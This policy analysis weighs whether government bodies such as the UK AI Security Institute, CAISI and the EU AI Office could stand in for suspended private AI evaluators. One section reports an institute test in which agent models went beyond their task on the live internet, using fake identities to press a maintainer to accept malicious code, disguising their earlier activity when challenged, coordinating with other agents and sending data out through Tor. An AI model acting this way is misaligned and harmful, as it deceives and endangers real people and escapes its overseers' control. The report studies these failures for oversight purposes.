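Suppose an authority suspends the only private evaluator that checks a developer's models for a dangerous ability, three weeks before a release. To take over, the government's team needs access to the model under a law or contract that covers this particular work. An agreement to test for hacking, for example, may not give the team the developer's training records. The team also needs people who can start at once, enough computing power, and premises and clearances that satisfy the developer and the security services. Its methods have to suit current models, or it will spend the three weeks writing new tests.

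The takeover also needs a trigger and an end date. Unless the trigger is settled in advance, officials could use up the three weeks arguing about whether a suspended evaluator counts as a failed one. The government may also keep the work for years if nobody has settled when it ends, and private organisations will then have little reason to train a successor.

A fallback can be useful even if it replaces only some of the lost tests. In the earlier worked example, an eight-month gap in testing cost $2 million a month, or $16 million in total, so the authority gave up the $10 million benefit of excluding an evaluator. If a government team starts after one month and covers 60 per cent of the lost tests by value, the first month still costs $2 million, but the other seven cost $5.6 million. The total of $7.6 million is less than the benefit, so the authority can exclude the evaluator. The benefit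 would exceed the cost as long as the team covered more than about 43 per cent of the lost tests by value.

That calculation assumes the team had nothing else to do. If it has to drop routine tests worth $500,000 a month for those seven months, the total cost rises from $7.6 million to $11.1 million, and the authority backs down again. A government that treats a busy testing team as its fallback therefore counts some of the same capacity twice.

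### How ready the UK, US and EU are

The UK institute comes closest to meeting these requirements. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent, CAISI. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the UK's October budget added £120 million, almost two years of the institute's current spending.

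The AI Security Institute's weakness is access. IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports a parliamentary committee's finding that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. Asked in a written question in July 2025 whether the institute would get any, the minister talked about existing regulators and did not promise it any powers (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

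In September 2026 the institute's access to models turned out to depend on the US government as well as on developers. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organisations had the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern and as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

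The interruption was only partial, since the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. That was more than two weeks after the reports of the White House request. Testing periods before a release are so short that even a brief diplomatic delay can take up the whole period.

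CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce and also relies on voluntary agreements. Other parts of the US government test models too, so the government may have more people and better classified facilities for this work than CAISI's small budget suggests. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop classified benchmarks for AI hacking and a voluntary scheme for early government access. Congressman Andy Ogles described the order at a hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He did not mention a role for Commerce. It isn't clear which agency would be expected to step in if an American evaluator failed.

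The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with a legal right to access a model. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer hasn't provided enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access, including to source code, and appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could begin using these powers in August 2026.

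The Act doesn't list an evaluator's suspension as a reason for an evaluation, but losing an outside report could leave the Commission with too little information, which is one of the listed reasons. Staffing is the harder problem. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 people, but many of them work on policy, research funding or industrial strategy. If the office hires independent experts from the same few private evaluators, it gives the field legal access but hardly any more people.

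| Requirement | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power on two grounds |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A much smaller team | More than 125, many of them not testers |
| Computing | Priority use of public supercomputers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cleared facilities | Can use national-security expertise | Other agencies have them | Unclear |
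| Current methods | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards | Hacking and biology | Partly from outside experts |
| Trigger for a takeover | None known | None known | None specific to a lost evaluator |
| End date | None known | None known | None known |
| Main sources | Mint; IT Pro; AI Security Institute | Mint; Hendrix | EU AI Act |

The UK institute could probably take over tests for hacking and for help with chemical or biological weapons. It also tests safeguards and how models behave as agents, so it could do some of METR's work on autonomy. CAISI has tested OpenAI's models for hacking and biological risks, but on its budget it would struggle to cover several developers at once. The EU office could legally look into almost any systemic risk, but it could cover only those for which it found experts.

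None of the three could easily replace METR's team inside Anthropic, because that work depends on employee-like access to the company's tools and staff, which no government is publicly known to have. They also aren't set up to perform the annual compliance audits that Illinois will require. Governments are therefore best able to fill in for private evaluators on hacking and biology, where they have long had expertise, and least able to do so on deception and company-wide audits, where private replacements are also scarce.

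### England's local audits and the Boeing 737 MAX

England once had public auditors who could have stepped in when private firms fell behind. Until 2012 a public body, the Audit Commission, used its own staff to audit most councils and gave the rest of the work to private firms. The government then transferred the commission's audits and most of its auditors to private firms, and closed the commission in 2015.

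The private market later fell far behind. By the deadline in September 2023, only about 1 per cent of councils and other local bodies had published audited accounts for 2022–23, and the backlog had passed 900 audit opinions. In December 2024 ministers proposed a Local Audit Office that would oversee the market and, in time, carry out some audits itself. They introduced a bill to create the office in July 2025 and aimed to open it in autumn 2026, so on the government's timetable it would open three years after the backlog peaked. It would have to recruit auditors from the same shrinking profession as the private firms.

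The government cleared the backlog of old accounts by setting a deadline of 13 December 2024, which auditors met in hundreds of cases by declining to give an opinion. If a law requires AI tests that nobody is available to run, those tests will probably be skipped too, because officials can waive a test in a day but need years to build a team to run it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration moved much faster against Boeing. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. On 26 November the agency told Boeing that only agency inspectors would issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft from then on. These certificates confirm that each plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing employees had previously issued some of them on the agency's behalf.

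The agency needed only a letter to do this because the power it had delegated still belonged to it. It also had inspectors who knew the aircraft and the procedure, and it had time to prepare, since the grounding lasted another year and Boeing did not resume deliveries until December 2020. An AI regulator would have none of these advantages if it had never held the power to test, had no testers of its own and faced a release in three weeks.

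The takeover also lasted much longer than an emergency would. The agency said it would keep issuing the certificates until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality controls, and it started handing back some of the work only in September 2025, when it and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. A condition like that makes more sense than a fixed date if the private party may not improve on schedule, but somebody needs to check regularly whether the party has met it.

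Boeing is an imperfect comparison because it was certifying its own planes, as a developer does when it tests its own models. Checking a finished plane against an approved design is also more routine than finding out what a new AI model can do. If the agency had tried to take back all the design analysis that Boeing's engineers did for it, it would have needed far more experts and probably far more than a year.

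### The case for public testers

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes the most detailed argument for public testing. It covers nine systems of inspection, including those for aircraft, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The study compares them by how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information was and how concentrated the industry was. Public bodies generally did more of the inspection where these factors were high. Private testers did most of it where there were many products and the risks were well understood, as with radio devices.

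Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in AI tests that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internal workings and involve sensitive information. They would have private evaluators, under public supervision, run simpler tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs and do most audits of companies' governance and security. A public tester doesn't need a developer to hire it again, so it has less reason to soften a finding. It can also get security clearances and a legal mandate more easily.

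The study shows who does the testing in other industries, but not whether they do it well, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Nuclear regulators, for example, might do more of their own testing because politicians wanted visible control after an accident. The argument about incentives is stronger, and it does not depend on the nine cases.

Stein and colleagues also estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. They took the staffing of public bodies in comparable industries and scaled it to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion. They call this a first, simplistic estimate, and the industry has grown much larger since. They also assume that gathering evidence about a single threat may take up to a dozen people. At that rate, 100 technical staff doing nothing else could investigate about eight threats at once.

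The study suggests that a public body prepare for sudden increases in work by either keeping some staff free or maintaining a pool of accredited outside experts whom it can appoint quickly under agreements signed in advance. The pool would be cheaper, but it would be a poor fallback if its members worked for the evaluator that the authority had just suspended, or for others already short of staff. Retired specialists and academics would be safer choices. Stein and colleagues also want public bodies to have access to private auditors' information so that they can learn from it. A government team that had read a private evaluator's methods and past results could take over its work much sooner.

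### The case against

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves evaluators should not run evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. If it had its own testing team, it might compare private evaluators with that team and be lenient about mistakes both made. It would also gain work, and perhaps a larger budget, each time it suspended a private competitor. Or it might spare a bad evaluator because its own staff were too busy to take over.

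This is a good argument against giving one office both approval and testing, but not against public testing, since a government can assign the two jobs to separate agencies. CAISI would be a poor choice as the American fallback, however, if Congress also gives it the licensing role that one draft bill proposes.

Even a separate public tester can damage the private evaluators it is supposed to back up. If government tests are free, developers may prefer them to paid ones, and private evaluators will lose the income they need to train people. The country would then depend more on the government's testers and have fewer organisations able to replace them.

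Governments also change their minds. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the approving body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps, and all three affect a testing body at least as much. The White House's request in September 2026 interrupted a foreign government's access within days or weeks, without a change in the law. A new government could cut a testing budget almost as easily, especially if the fallback team had gone three years without an emergency.

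Pay is a problem even for the best-funded institute. Mint reports that many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join. People who care about the mission will accept lower pay for a while, but a quiet standby job would be harder to fill than one with early access to the world's most capable models. Brundage and colleagues argue for developing private auditors partly because it is risky to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. A public fallback alongside private evaluators is consistent with their argument, so long as the government does not become the only organisation that can run an important test.

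### When the UK institute's tests went wrong

In July 2026, while Irregular's open internet connections were coming to light, the UK institute also had an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise hacking, by running seven models through a total of 122 attempts. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

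In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The most serious actions were part of an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. An agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

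The institute found no real-world harm from the incidents, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. It also accepted that its own choices had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Some prompts contained an error that made the agents believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The institute had not instructed the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

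Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, while the institute had opened one on purpose. Both had trusted models to stay within a task's limits and had not watched them closely enough. In a statement about the recent incidents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer said that relying on detection afterwards would not be enough. The institute still handled its accident much better than Irregular did. It noticed the problem after days instead of months, and in early August it published the number of actions, the causes and the planned fixes.

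Anthropic halted its outside cyber tests on 23 July. Five days later, the institute stopped all its related evaluations and cut its own staff's access to the most capable models. If an authority had wanted to suspend Irregular that week, the most obvious public replacement would also have been unavailable. Private and public testers had made the same assumption about how models would behave, and that summer it turned out to be wrong for newer models in both cases. Government testing is of little use as a fallback when the problem that stops a private evaluator also stops the government's tests.

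### Who holds a public tester to account

The institute investigated itself first. It reported the activity to the software platform GitHub, which confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service, and it contacted other affected parties. It also said it planned for METR to carry out an independent review, though the two were still settling the scope. No review appears to be public yet. METR has the skill to do this, but it works in the same small field and may want the institute's cooperation later. If governments also expected the institute to take over from METR in an emergency, each organisation would influence the other's reputation.

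Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly." That was true once the alarm had sounded, but Narayan was defending a body inside his own department. He may have been right to defend it, since punishing the institute for an honest disclosure could teach other testers to keep quiet. But someone with no stake in the institute's reputation should have decided whether to punish it.

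Parliament wasn't supervising the institute closely. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and that its request had been confirmed only that week. The committee seems to have asked before the accident, so the delay doesn't show that the institute was avoiding questions about it. Outsiders can't easily make up for the weak supervision by talking to staff, who have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint.

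As far as is publicly known, nobody penalised the institute, and a suitable penalty is hard to identify. A fine would move money from one public account to another. Excluding the institute would remove the UK's main source of technical advice on the most capable models. Ministers could replace its director or cut its budget, but a budget cut would hurt the public more than the people at fault. A public tester can therefore also be hard to penalise when there are few alternatives to it.

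Developers have power over the government's testing institute because they can withhold their models from it. Anthropic's new safety conditions for outside cyber testers presumably apply to the institute too, and Anthropic could withdraw access over an unwelcome finding as easily as over an unsafe test.

An outside regulator would be a better judge. In November a Commons committee called for one separate from the institute, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay a model's release, while the institute would supply technical evidence. The committee also wanted statutory powers of access to models, which would remove the institute's greatest weakness as a fallback. The regulator's proposed powers cover only developers, so Parliament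 would have to extend them to public testers.

A regulator with such powers could impose on the institute most of the graduated penalties meant for private evaluators. It could even suspend the institute's cyber tests if private evaluators were ready to take them over. Professional Security reports that the October budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. If the unit could investigate the institute as well as companies, the institute would at least not conduct the first inquiry itself.

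### Keeping a fallback in practice

A government team that waits for emergencies will get worse at testing while it waits. Suppose a team of 20 loses 30 per cent of its people each year and doesn't replace them because there is no urgent work. After two years about ten are left, and they are probably not the best ten. Their accounts at developers may have lapsed, and if a leading developer releases a model every two months, they will have missed the chance to test about a dozen models.

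AISI was testing new models constantly when it misjudged the risk of open internet access. It said the risk had been acceptable with earlier models but that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A team that had last run a live test two years earlier would have had even less chance of noticing how much the models had changed.

The obvious remedy is to give government testers a steady share of real tests. The arrangement between Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration works somewhat like this. The agency's inspectors issue certificates every other week, which keeps them in practice. Government AI testers would likewise keep their clearances and accounts active and find faulty tools before an emergency.

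Giving government testers a small share of the work keeps them in practice but doesn't provide much capacity. In the earlier capacity example, excluding the largest evaluator left a gap of 25 staff-months against a yearly demand of 85. If government testers normally did a tenth of the work, or 8.5 staff-months, they would have to almost triple their output to fill that gap. If they normally did a fifth, they would have to increase it by about half, which they could perhaps manage for a few months by postponing research. But private evaluators would then lose a fifth of their work in normal times, and some might shrink or close.

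Government testers could avoid taking that work by repeating private tests instead of replacing them. This costs more, but it helps catch softened findings. In the original worked example, the authority caught 30 per cent of lapses, and a penalty had to exceed about $6.7 million to deter. Suppose the government repeats one test in five, chosen at random, and notices 80 per cent of the lapses in those it repeats. The overall chance of catching a lapse rises to about 41 per cent, and a penalty of about $4.9 million is then enough. For the original $4 million fine to deter, the government would have to repeat more than a third of all tests.

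Private evaluators shouldn't know which tests the government will repeat until they have submitted their reports, or they will take extra care only with those tests. The government's testers shouldn't choose the tests either, since they would probably pick the newest models and the most interesting risks. An independent administrator could draw the tests at random while making sure that each government team got at least one or two a year in its own field. For some risks, that would mean repeating well over a fifth of the tests, because there are so few.

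The scheme would also need developers to give the government access to their models twice as often as they might like, and in the UK they can refuse. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that OpenAI's representative told MPs the company could halt a model's training or release if the institute or an intelligence agency raised a serious warning, and that Anthropic's promised the company would withdraw a model if either body gave convincing evidence of danger. But the institute can't find such evidence in a model it isn't allowed to test, so a law guaranteeing access would strengthen the fallback more than another promise to act on its results.
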